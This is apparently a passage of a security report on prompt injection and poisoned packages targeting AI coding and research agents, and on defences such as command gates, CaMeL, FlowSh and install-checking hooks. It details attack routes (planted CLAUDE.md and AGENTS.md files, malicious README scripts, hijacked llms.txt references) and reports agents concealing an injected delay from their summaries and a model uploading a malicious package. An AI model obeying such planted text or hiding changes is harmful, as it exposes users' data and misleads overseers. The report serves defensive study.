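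| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stops it | Probably lets it through, because the project's own pipeline signed it | Stops it |

Lockfiles work best here, and the March attack offers some evidence for them. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, reports that people who ran LiteLLM from its official container image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies. But a lockfile covers only packages that someone has already installed. The agent in the running example adds a missing package by hand to fix an import error, so it has no earlier hash to check the package against.

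The three-day rule, which PyPI recommends and calls a dependency cooldown, does cover new packages. It works only if someone else finds the malware during the wait, and it can delay an urgent security fix.

### What unattended installation changes

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how malware from the March attack reached the company. An engineer opened the coding tool Cursor, which automatically started a local MCP server. A helper program then downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM, although nobody had decided to install anything and no model had read a malicious instruction. According to FutureSearch's (2026) timeline, the attackers uploaded that version at 10:52 and the engineer's laptop had it at 10:58.

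The engineer noticed the malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the laptop had 11,000 processes and froze. The engineer asked Claude Code to investigate. It first attributed the suspicious code to itself, because it wraps some of its own commands in a similar way. After more questions, it found the malicious package, and within minutes it had reproduced the attack in a container.

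Unattended package installation increases the chance of hitting a short-lived attack. A researcher who installed LiteLLM once a week, at a random time and without pinning the version, would have had about a 1.5% chance of installing it during the attack's window of 2 hours and 32 minutes on PyPI. An agent that installed it unpinned in a fresh environment every two hours would certainly have done so during that window. Unattended installation also removes the person who might notice a problem. On a shared login node, a slowdown looks like the result of somebody else's heavy job, and an agent that deletes its environment afterwards also deletes the malicious package.

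An agent can also upload a malicious package to a public index itself. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded one to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The test's instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic judged that the model had discounted evidence that its environment was real, but found no attempt at concealment.

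### Injection into agents that run GitHub workflows

Many software projects let an agent review proposed changes or sort bug reports on GitHub. The agent starts automatically when someone submits text, with a token that gives it some control over the project. In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported that such workflows passed outsiders' text directly into the agent's prompt. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference among the affected tools. Google fixed the problem in Gemini CLI after Aikido sent it a working example. By default, Claude Code and Codex act only for people with write access to the project, but they are exposed when a project turns this restriction off.

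GitInject, the test system of Isbarov and colleagues, runs real workflows on temporary GitHub repositories. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with five runs of each, and every provider's tool was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The table shows how many attacks worked when the planted instruction was in the text of an issue or proposed change, and when it was in a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md.

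| Model | Issue or change description | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Most of these models ignored an instruction from a stranger but followed the same instruction when the harness presented it as project guidance. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the harness. Zero successful attacks in five runs is weak evidence of resistance, since it is still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. The tests did not include the Claude 5 models or GPT-6 Astra.

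One of the attacks required no stolen token or shell command. The proposed change added a flawed security module and a CLAUDE.md file with a note to the reviewer that another team handled that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but not when it was included. A similar file in a repository could steer an agent away from a questionable statistical step, so the agent would not report it.

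The researchers also tested fixes against nine attacks and five ordinary reviews. Stopping GitHub's checkout step from saving its token to disk blocked three attacks without disrupting any reviews. Also limiting the agent's tools and deleting Markdown files left two attacks working, and four of the five reviews still worked. Ignoring outsiders' contributions as well stopped all nine attacks, but only three reviews still worked. Deleting Markdown files would be a poor fit for the reproduction task because the README is usually a Markdown file.

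At least one real attack seems to have used this route. Isbarov and colleagues cite a post-mortem of an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline on 17 February 2026, and describe the attack as prompt injection followed by cache poisoning and credential theft. Of the incidents here, this is the clearest case in which planted text appears to have helped a real attacker, though the target was a software product rather than a research project.

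### Packages and documents that redirect an agent

An attack demonstrated on Codex combines both risks covered in this report. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a security team built a malicious Go library, added it to a small test project, and then asked Codex to change a greeting.

1. The build step ran the library's code, as it would for any dependency.
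2. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex, and did nothing malicious anywhere else.
3. Inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with the attacker's instructions.
4. Codex read the file as project guidance. It added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary.

NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack added no significant risk, since a malicious dependency can already run code, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that assessment fair, and it is for a developer who reads every changed line. But Codex had no internet access in this test, so a library designed only to steal data could not have sent any out. Redirecting the agent put the library's change into a proposed update that a person would probably accept.

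Such an attacker could do more to a research agent than cause a delay. A package could leave an instruction to use a looser filter, and the agent would write the filter into code that suited the analysis and not mention it in the summary. The package could instead edit the analysis script directly, but the attacker would need to know the script in advance. The planted file was not in the project's version history, so it would help if the harness refused guidance files that appear after the task has started. NVIDIA's account does not name the model version or give a success rate.

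An attacker may be able to exploit genuine documentation that has gone out of date, without writing a malicious README. Some companies publish a file called llms.txt, which tells agents how to install and use their software. The company Pandex studied 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or mistaken references, some of them to package names and web domains that anyone could claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (2 September 2026). The researchers claimed some of these and published harmless code that reported back when it ran. The first report came within four minutes, which is weak evidence by itself that an agent ran the code, since security scanners also run new packages. Later reports came from agents at large, well-known companies. More worryingly, the researchers found one case in which someone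 else had already used the trick to spread malware.

Asking an agent to check a package for safety may trigger an attack hidden in the package. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested this in mid-2026 in a demonstration called "Friendly Fire". The institute added a README passage to a copy of geopy, a Python library for finding the coordinates of an address. The passage recommended a security checker that was really a malicious program. The institute then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both ran the program without asking for approval, in modes where a classifier decides which commands need human approval.

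The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate. It did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt in the Trajectory Labs tests. The attack or the version of Claude Code could explain the difference. The result fits Willison's warning about instructions that could appear in any legitimate project.

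Both companies' disclosure policies exclude this kind of attack, so the institute simply informed them. Vendors have patched several flaws in how their harnesses load configuration files, but there is no obvious patch for a README that recommends running a script. The institute advises against letting any agent that can run code read untrusted data, which would rule out the reproduction task.

### Planted text in the wild

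Planted instructions do appear on ordinary web pages, but rarely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed instances on 9,676 pages, from a search of 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 web crawl. That is about one page in 124,000. The paper reports another 3,300 found through search engines for internet-connected machines, but those searches looked for known phrases, so they cannot be used to estimate how common planted text is.

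The most common template in the crawl was an instruction to return random numbers. Other instructions were meant to protect a site's content, identify bots or improve somebody's reputation. Most of the injected text was not meant to take over a computer. Site operators planted about 81% of the instances on their own sites, and under 2% came from visitors' comments. About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

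The researchers also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed injected instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received a page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. This is a reason for a harness to preserve that structure.

If an agent read 1,000 pages at random, it would have less than a 1% chance of encountering any of this text. The true risk could be higher because an attacker would choose pages that agents are likely to visit, and because the search relied on 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A README that recommends a malicious script in ordinary language contains none of these phrases. The measurement is therefore good evidence about crude injections on the web, but it provides little evidence about the kind that fooled agents in the README and log experiments.

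Researchers have hidden instructions to language models in their own papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding them in 17 preprints whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Most were short demands for a favourable review, set in white or very small type and aimed at reviewers who had a language model do the review. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. A demand for praise would have little effect on an agent reproducing an analysis, but an instruction about which results to report could be hidden in the same way.

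In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added a hidden instruction telling coding agents to delete their users' tests. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and refused to follow it, but other agents did not.

In the most recent case, in early December 2026, a developer found that the official command-line tool for Alibaba Cloud, a paid service, was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to provide the computer's login name, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts.

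The developer supplied nothing, another user could not reproduce the behaviour, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. But the connection had a valid certificate for the company's own domain and the message was genuine, so checking where it came from would not have helped.

### How much the demonstrations prove

Many published attacks on agents stop well short of the damage described as possible. To harm a project through its GitHub workflow, an attacker has to start the workflow, get the agent to read the attacker's text, mislead the model, and use the agent's credentials to cause the harm. Any of these steps can fail. For example, outsiders cannot start many workflows, and GitHub's default token is short-lived and works only in its own repository.

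| Demonstration | How far the attack ran | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Aikido | Working example sent to Google; some evidence withheld | No rate given |
| GitInject | Full attacks on temporary repositories | Five runs per attack |
| NVIDIA | Codex proposed the altered code for a test project | One case described |
| Pandex | Harmless code ran on outsiders' machines | First report within four minutes |
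| AI Now Institute | Planted program ran on the researchers' own machine | Repeated successes, no rate |

This objection applies most to Aikido's claim, which covers four tools but, in CyberScoop's account, has only Google's fix as outside confirmation. It applies least to GitInject, which checked what had actually happened to each repository.

Incomplete tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 ways of delivering an attack on live GitHub workflows, 14 of which worked, and compared the results with three simulators' predictions. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. One attack relied on stealing a file in which GitHub had saved a login token, but the simulated machine had no such file. The simulators were not designed for GitHub workflows, so the comparison does not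 discredit their results elsewhere.

Some of the obstacles that protect GitHub projects are also absent on a research cluster. The attacker does not have to trigger the agent, because the researcher launches it and tells it to read the repository. Misleading the model is just as hard on a cluster, but a successful attacker gains more, because the agent has the researcher's own access instead of a short-lived token.

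### How many cases reached research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which planted text made an agent leak a research group's data or change its results. No named research project is among the confirmed victims of the package attacks above. Universities were exposed, though. Nagoya University's *Security information about PyTorch* (2023) told the university's users to uninstall torchtriton, and METU passed on the LiteLLM warning, but neither notice reports a victim.

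The count of zero is hard to interpret because cases could easily go undetected or unreported. FutureSearch's engineer caught the LiteLLM malware because of a programming error, and a stolen login key does not show which package took it. If an agent sends a file to an approved service, the request looks ordinary, and a false result looks like a failed replication. A university that discovered a case might prefer not to publish it, whereas outsiders can count downloads from a public package index using its logs.

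Other biases make the risk look larger. Security companies gain customers from alarming findings and have little reason to publish attacks that failed. News reports tend to quote download counts because nobody knows how many victims there were.

Computing centres could reduce this uncertainty for package attacks. PyTorch published a short command that checks whether a Python environment contains the malicious torchtriton program. A centre that ran it across its users' environments in January 2023 could have counted the affected accounts whose environments still existed.

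## Designs that enforce rules outside the model

The fixes that worked in GitInject changed what the harness loaded or allowed, without changing the model. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued in February 2026 that agents doing high-stakes science need this kind of protection because training can't guarantee that a model will ignore an attacker's instructions. Their paper presents a formal argument and a design, but no measurements.

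### The forgeability theorem

As Bhattarai and Vu define it, a system has *command-data separation* if a trusted part of it sorts every input *x* with a function prov(*x*), which returns either "command" or "data", and three conditions hold:

- The label depends on the channel through which the input arrived, not on its wording.
- The system can check the label before it acts, and an attacker can't change it.
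- Nothing labelled as data can set off an operation reserved for commands.

Processors already do something similar when they use the permissions on a block of memory, not its contents, to determine whether to execute it.

The theorem concerns agents without such a function. Suppose trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one stream of tokens, and only the stream's content and the model's computation determine which passages count as commands. Then an attacker can write some text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. The same applies to a second model that screens the stream.

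The proof is a sketch. Training teaches the model to treat some texts as commands and others as data. An attacker can search for a text that the model mistakes for a command, such as an imitation system prompt or an optimised string. The learned distinction depends only on content, which the attacker controls, so no such distinction can rule out forged commands.

The sketch assumes that there is always some outside text that the system will treat as an instruction. A filter that labelled everything as data would rule out such text, but it would also ignore the user. The argument works in the simplest case, where the system obeys an instruction because of its wording alone and the attacker can copy that wording exactly. Real harnesses can stop outside text from producing the genuine role markers, so the attacker can only imitate them. The model still has only a learned tendency to respect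 the markers, but whether some text overcomes that tendency has to be tested. In the 2026 competition, participants found such texts for all 13 models.

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem also leaves room for a very low attack rate, because it only rules out a guarantee that a model will never obey a planted instruction. A model that samples its output gives almost any response at least a tiny probability, so the theorem would hold even for a model that obeyed one planted instruction in a billion. They say that they don't expect every agent to be compromised and that training can reduce attacks, but that a 5% rate is little comfort when one success can expose credentials. A laboratory could accept a rate of one in a billion, but no test can show that a rate is that low against attacks nobody has invented yet.

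### A gate, labels and a divided agent

In Bhattarai and Vu's Trinity Defense Architecture, the model is an untrusted component that can suggest actions but can't carry them out.

The command gate is a reference monitor, a small trusted program that checks every security-relevant action against fixed rules before the action can run. Its definition has four parts, (𝒜, 𝒯, 𝒫, σ). The right-hand column applies them to the reproduction task.

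| Part | What it is | In the reproduction task |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒜 | A finite list of action types | Read a file, submit a job, upload a file |
| 𝒯 | The types of parameter each action accepts | A path, a job script, a web address |
| 𝒫 | Policy predicates, the rules | No confidential data to outside addresses |
| σ | The authorization function, which returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, its parameters and the context | Deny an upload of unpublished data |

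An action goes through three steps:

1. **Propose.** The model selects an action from the list and fills in its parameters.
2. **Decide.** The gate computes σ, using facts such as the user's identity and the labels on the data. No language model takes part.
3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call.

Bhattarai and Vu state a second theorem, that no model output can cause a denied action to be executed if σ is correct and every action passes through the gate. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. The hard part is meeting those assumptions and writing rules that deny the right actions.

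Information-flow control decides where data may go. Each file, message and memory entry carries a label, and the labels have an order:

UNTRUSTED ⊑ INTERNAL ⊑ CONFIDENTIAL

Before a transfer, the system compares the source's label with the destination's. Data may move up the order, but it may move down only if someone authorizes an exception, which the system records. For example, text from a public web page may go into a confidential report, but the report may not go into a public chat without an exception.

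This order protects secrets but doesn't indicate whether a text is believable. *Flowsh*, a shell for agents that Kim, Trampert and colleagues at Microsoft described in November 2026, gives data two separate labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it came from a trusted source. When a program combines two files, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either file was.

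Privilege separation divides the agent into a planner and a worker. The planner reads papers, web pages and other untrusted material and can propose actions, but has no privileged tools. The worker has those tools but can act only through the gate, and it receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields, not the raw documents. If a planted instruction takes over the planner, the planner's proposals must still pass the gate.

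### A planted upload request

Suppose the paper in the running example contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to upload the group's unpublished measurements to a web address for "validation". The planner reads the text and proposes the upload. The measurements are labelled CONFIDENTIAL and the address is UNTRUSTED, so the gate denies the request and logs it, regardless of how susceptible the planner is to the text.

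The white text could instead give a false value for the paper's main result. The planner would copy that value into the summary, and writing a summary is an authorized action. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their design can't prevent harm through authorized actions. But their claim elsewhere that privilege separation keeps untrusted inputs from directly affecting conclusions is too strong, because the planner both reads the paper and drafts the summary, and a reproduction has to depend on the paper.

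One of their sample rules also has a gap. It requires the user's confirmation before an agent reads confidential data if the *most recent* input was untrusted. The rule would stop applying as soon as the agent read something trusted, even though a planted sentence stays in the agent's prompt for many steps. Applying the rule to everything in the prompt would close the gap, but the reproduction agent reads the untrusted paper first, so it would then need confirmation for every confidential file.

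### How CaMeL fixes the program in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) credits it to Google DeepMind and welcomes it as an apparent advance. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the parts work together:

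1. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Outside data enters as the values of variables, which the privileged model never sees.
3. When the program needs to understand a text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from, and checks that history against a policy before each tool call.

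For a simple comparison of two numbers, the program might look like this:

```
paper = read_file("paper.pdf")
published = quarantined_model("Find the main effect size", paper)
log = read_file("job.log")
computed = quarantined_model("Find the main effect size", log)
write_file("summary.txt", compare(published, computed))
```

White text in the paper can't add an upload, because the program is already written and has no upload step, but it can still change the value of `published`. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can rewrite the message but can't change the recipient.

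A program may also contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which one runs. The attacker can choose among the paths the privileged model wrote but can't add a new one.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Three papers from 2026 include new tests of CaMeL. *SecureClaw* adapted the released code to run on AgentDojo. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without the policy checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-agent systems in which each agent ran CaMeL without policy checks.

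| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks on | None in the completed runs | 18 of 48, about half as many as with the checks off |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no policy checks | 0.2%, down from 12.9% without CaMeL | On a separate benchmark, 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL |

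Bhattarai and Vu aimed to keep the drop in task success below 10% for their own design. CaMeL's drops were much larger, although Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a smaller drop of 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The security gain is smaller for the same two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Older models therefore account for most of the drop in attack success from 12.9%. CaMeL could still protect newer models, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and attackers who adapt succeed more often.

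Much of the protection comes from writing the agent's program before it reads untrusted data. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks and found that 97 of the attacks needed a tool that no sensible program for the task would call. Settling the program in advance stops those attacks without any policy. In the other 47 pairs, the attacker tries to misuse a call that the task needs, such as a payment.

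Some attacks can succeed however well a system tracks data. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. If an attacker replaces the bill, the agent pays the attacker while doing exactly what the user asked. According to Garby and colleagues, this was one of only two attacks that succeeded in the CaMeL team's own tests. In the other, arguably a scoring error, the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

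A reproduction resembles the bill task because the researcher wants the agent to follow the repository's README. The privileged model can't read the README, so it has to guess the installation steps or write a program that carries out whatever instructions the README contains. In the tests without policy checks, a model that was told to precisely follow a file's instructions wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file, which gave the attacker control again.

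Planning ahead also gets harder as the environment grows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the method to agents that operate a desktop computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. A cluster is also open-ended, since a job can fail for reasons nobody listed beforehand. CaMeL's program must parse results that its author hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and few job logs come with such a description.

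### Gaps in the tracking, and proofs

Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking can miss a leak when a program skips a line of code. Suppose a public variable starts as True, and the program sets it to False only if a secret number is low. When the number is high, the program skips that line, so the variable stays labeled public even though its value reveals that the number is high. The program can then send an email if the variable is True. A blocked run also reveals one bit, and CaMeL's automatic retries could let an attacker collect a whole secret bit by bit.

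Dividing work among agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL and GPT-5.2. One agent queried a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the result and included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. On a cluster, an agent that reads a log and asks another to repair the job could pass on planted text in the same way. The proposed fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points.

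Garby and colleagues went further and proved, with the proof checker Lean, that their language for agent programs has no untracked flows, apart from what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. Their test agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 banking runs on GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, because the plan could mark chosen data as trustworthy. Both successful attacks were the bill attack, and in both the plan had marked the file as trustworthy.

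In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a simpler defence makes an agent "relatively secure". In this defence, a monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call, at or before the agent's first read of untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that an imaginary twin wouldn't also leak. The twin follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies.

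These proofs depend on when the lock takes effect. If it takes effect after the agent has read an untrusted email, data the agent already holds can leak, even if the agent has not yet opened a secret file. If a user approves "one email", an injected call can use up that approval before the intended email is sent. Having the user approve the exact text largely solves this, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something.

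For the reproduction task, Dongol's result suggests downloading the paper, repository and packages, then cutting off the network, all before the model reads any of them. The proof doesn't cover the agent in the running example, because it applies only to agents with a plan fixed in advance, and this agent's model chooses every call. Dongol also notes that a monitor that denies everything is trivially secure.

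### Agents that run arbitrary code

An agent that reproduces an analysis has to run Python, which is hard to control with a finite list of actions. The list could include "run this Python code", but that code could be any program. The gate can't block every program without stopping the agent's work. If it allows every program, its rule against uploads won't prevent them, because Python can open a network connection without calling the upload tool.

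The gate can't solve this by inspecting the code, because no checker can decide for every program what it will do. A one-line script that imports the repository's own module shows almost nothing of what will run. Even a short list of approved commands has this problem. Pytest, for example, loads and runs the project's own files (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026, *Authority Is Not a String*), so an agent that may run only pytest can still run a stranger's code.

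Bhattarai and Vu reply that a list of actions can grow to cover any legitimate use but can't include unbounded execution, and they call this restriction a feature. The restriction is reasonable for an agent that summarises papers and sends emails, but in a reproduction the legitimate use is running code of unknown content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications.

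**Narrow tools** are one response. The gate can evaluate calls to a tool that submits only a named job script, or that reads a CSV file and returns a regression table. Bouras and colleagues apply the idea to coding agents in CapScope. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which folders and commands the task needs. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it. Each sub-agent then gets only some of these permissions, so the one that runs the tests can't edit the source code. If it follows an instruction planted in the test output to replace a security key, the edit fails, even though another sub-agent has permission to edit that file.

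In two of the 75 test runs with CapScope, the prediction was too narrow and left out the permission that the repair needed. A list of banned commands is no easier to get right. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the enforcement mechanisms in the 39 papers that Rashidi surveyed deals with honest mistakes by the person writing the rules.

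In **approved environments**, a computing centre or the researcher prepares a set of checked packages in advance, and the agent may run any Python code but can't install more packages. This works well for new analyses that use standard libraries. Reproducing an earlier analysis is harder because it may need an old version or an obscure package that nobody has checked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar design, which allows a coding agent only trusted documentation and code, and judge that it significantly limits the agent's usefulness. Their safest design lets the agent see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. This leaves little room for a planted instruction, but it also omits the explanations and examples that a researcher would want the agent to use.

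**Limits at the edge of the sandbox** don't require anyone to predict what the code will do. Kim and colleagues let a command run and watch which files it opens and which sites it contacts. The label of the whole command combines the labels of everything that might have influenced it:

label(command) = label(prompt) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

The symbol ⊔ means "combine and keep every restriction". FlowSh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take data back once a server has it. If the policy forbids an effect, the user can approve or refuse it.

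The FlowSh paper gives an example close to this report's running example. A user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with related work, and one of the papers contains an instruction to install a package called acme-compare and run it on the project's design document. FlowSh asks the user before letting the installation change a protected folder, because the agent has read untrusted text. If the package runs anyway, it can read the design document but can't send it out without approval, even if FlowSh hasn't recognised the package as malicious.

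The labels still depend on someone's judgement about what to trust. In their tests, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted, and their policy let a command send confidential data anywhere if everything it had read was trusted. A compromised release like LiteLLM's would have counted as trusted, and could have sent out any confidential file that was also labelled trusted. A stricter policy would prevent this but lead to more requests for approval.

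FlowSh would also need changes to work on a cluster. It monitors each command on one machine and stops all of that command's processes when the command ends, but a submitted job starts later on a different machine. The scheduler would have to pass the labels on to the job, and the machines that run jobs would need the same monitor.

Even then, a false result could get through. FlowSh's test policy allows commands that have read untrusted data to write in the working folder, because the agent couldn't do its job otherwise. The paper, the repository and the CSV file all came from outside, so the summary of a reproduction would always be labeled untrusted, whether the number in it was right or planted.

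## Tests of execution-time checks, sandboxes and dependency controls

A text filter, an install check, a sandbox and a lockfile could all protect the same reproduction task, but they act at different times. The table lists the main defences in the order they act and gives their effect on each risk.

| When it acts | Examples | Planted text | Leaked data | Malicious or unrecorded software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
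| Before the model reads | Filters for documents and tool output | Can remove some of it | Helps only if planted text would have caused the leak | No effect on a package's code |
| Before a command runs | Install checks, policy checks | Leaves the text in place but can stop the action it asks for | Can block an upload command | Can refuse a package |
| While it runs | Sandboxes, egress control | Limits the damage | Can block outgoing connections | Limits what malicious code can reach |
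| After it has run | Audits, logs, saved package lists | Can show what the agent read | Too late to prevent it | Can find a bad package and record what ran |

The two middle rows are execution-time validation, which checks an action after the agent proposes it and before or while it runs. These checks matter because screening has mixed results. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the altered READMEs in Kao and colleagues' experiment, but commercial filters missed almost every attack in Shah's logs. Rashidi cites a finding that no injection defence catches everything once attackers adapt to it, so execution-time checks have to work even when some planted text gets through.

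### A check before each installation

Bagmar and Saraf, whose experiments showed how rarely agents question a package's source, also built a defence for Claude Code. It is a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop, written in about 400 lines of Python. The hook receives each command before the shell does. If the command is a pip install, the hook runs seven checks and blocks the command if any of them flags it.

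| Check | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Similar name | The name is one edit, one swapped pair of letters or one separator away from a popular package |
| Existence | PyPI has no package with that name |
| Age | The package first appeared less than 30 days ago |
| Source | The command uses an index other than PyPI or its test server, or turns off certificate checks |
| Requirements file | The file contains an index address or a vulnerable version |
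| pip settings | The command points pip to a different configuration file |
| Known flaw | The requested version has a listed vulnerability, and a fixed release exists |

No language model takes part in the decision. The agent receives the warnings and can pass them to the user or correct the command.

The hook caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. It missed the error message that recommended an unnecessary package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks normal. Every model had refused to install it, since the suggestion visibly came from an error message and not from the project's manifest. No model refused to install a package version with a known flaw, which the hook detects by querying a public database. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 also caught 10 of the 11 without the hook, so the two together would cover all 11.

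Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook only on attacks they had built it to catch, and nobody tried to bypass it. They acknowledge that it misses installations whose command names no package, such as when the tool uv installs the packages listed in a project's files. It also doesn't check transitive dependencies. They count their Makefile attack among the ten that the hook caught, but in their outline the hook checks only commands that are themselves pip installs. An agent that followed the README's instructions and ran the Makefile would seem to bypass the hook.

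The LiteLLM releases would probably also have passed, since they came from PyPI under an established name and no database listed the malicious version in its first hours. On FutureSearch's laptop, the hook would not have run, because the editor started the installation without an agent issuing a command. The age check works better against new package names. According to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded during a misconfigured test was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The hook would have blocked it as too new.

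To estimate false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The hook flagged five (0.5%), all with names very close to another package's, such as tomli and toml. The rate may be higher for research software, which includes many obscure packages and some very new ones. The source check would also block PyTorch's own index until someone added it to the trusted list.

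The check for known flaws would also block old package versions that a researcher may need to reproduce a result, and it suggests the lowest fixed version instead. An agent could accept that suggestion without telling the researcher, so the harness would need to log the change.

Tencent (2026) has released a similar defence, a plugin called Atuin that checks dependency decisions before Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, acts on them.

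### Security prompts and reviews

A written instruction takes much less effort to add than a hook. Bagmar and Saraf tested three instructions, ranging from vague to specific, on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini in Codex. Each percentage below is based on 15 runs from June 2026, five per model.

| Instruction added to the task | Caught an index hidden in the requirements file | Caught a version with a known flaw |
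|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any index other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The instructions helped only with the danger they named. None mentioned versions, and the agents installed the flawed version every time, even when one of them remarked that it was old. The earlier test with Sonnet 4.6 showed that an instruction to check versions does work.

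The benefit of the vaguest instruction is doubtful. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the hidden index in 9 of 30 runs with no security instruction, close to the 33% rate with the vaguest one. The two specific instructions did clearly better than either baseline. But a researcher who writes such an instruction has to know which danger to name, and an attacker can use the README to argue against it, which Bagmar and Saraf did not test.

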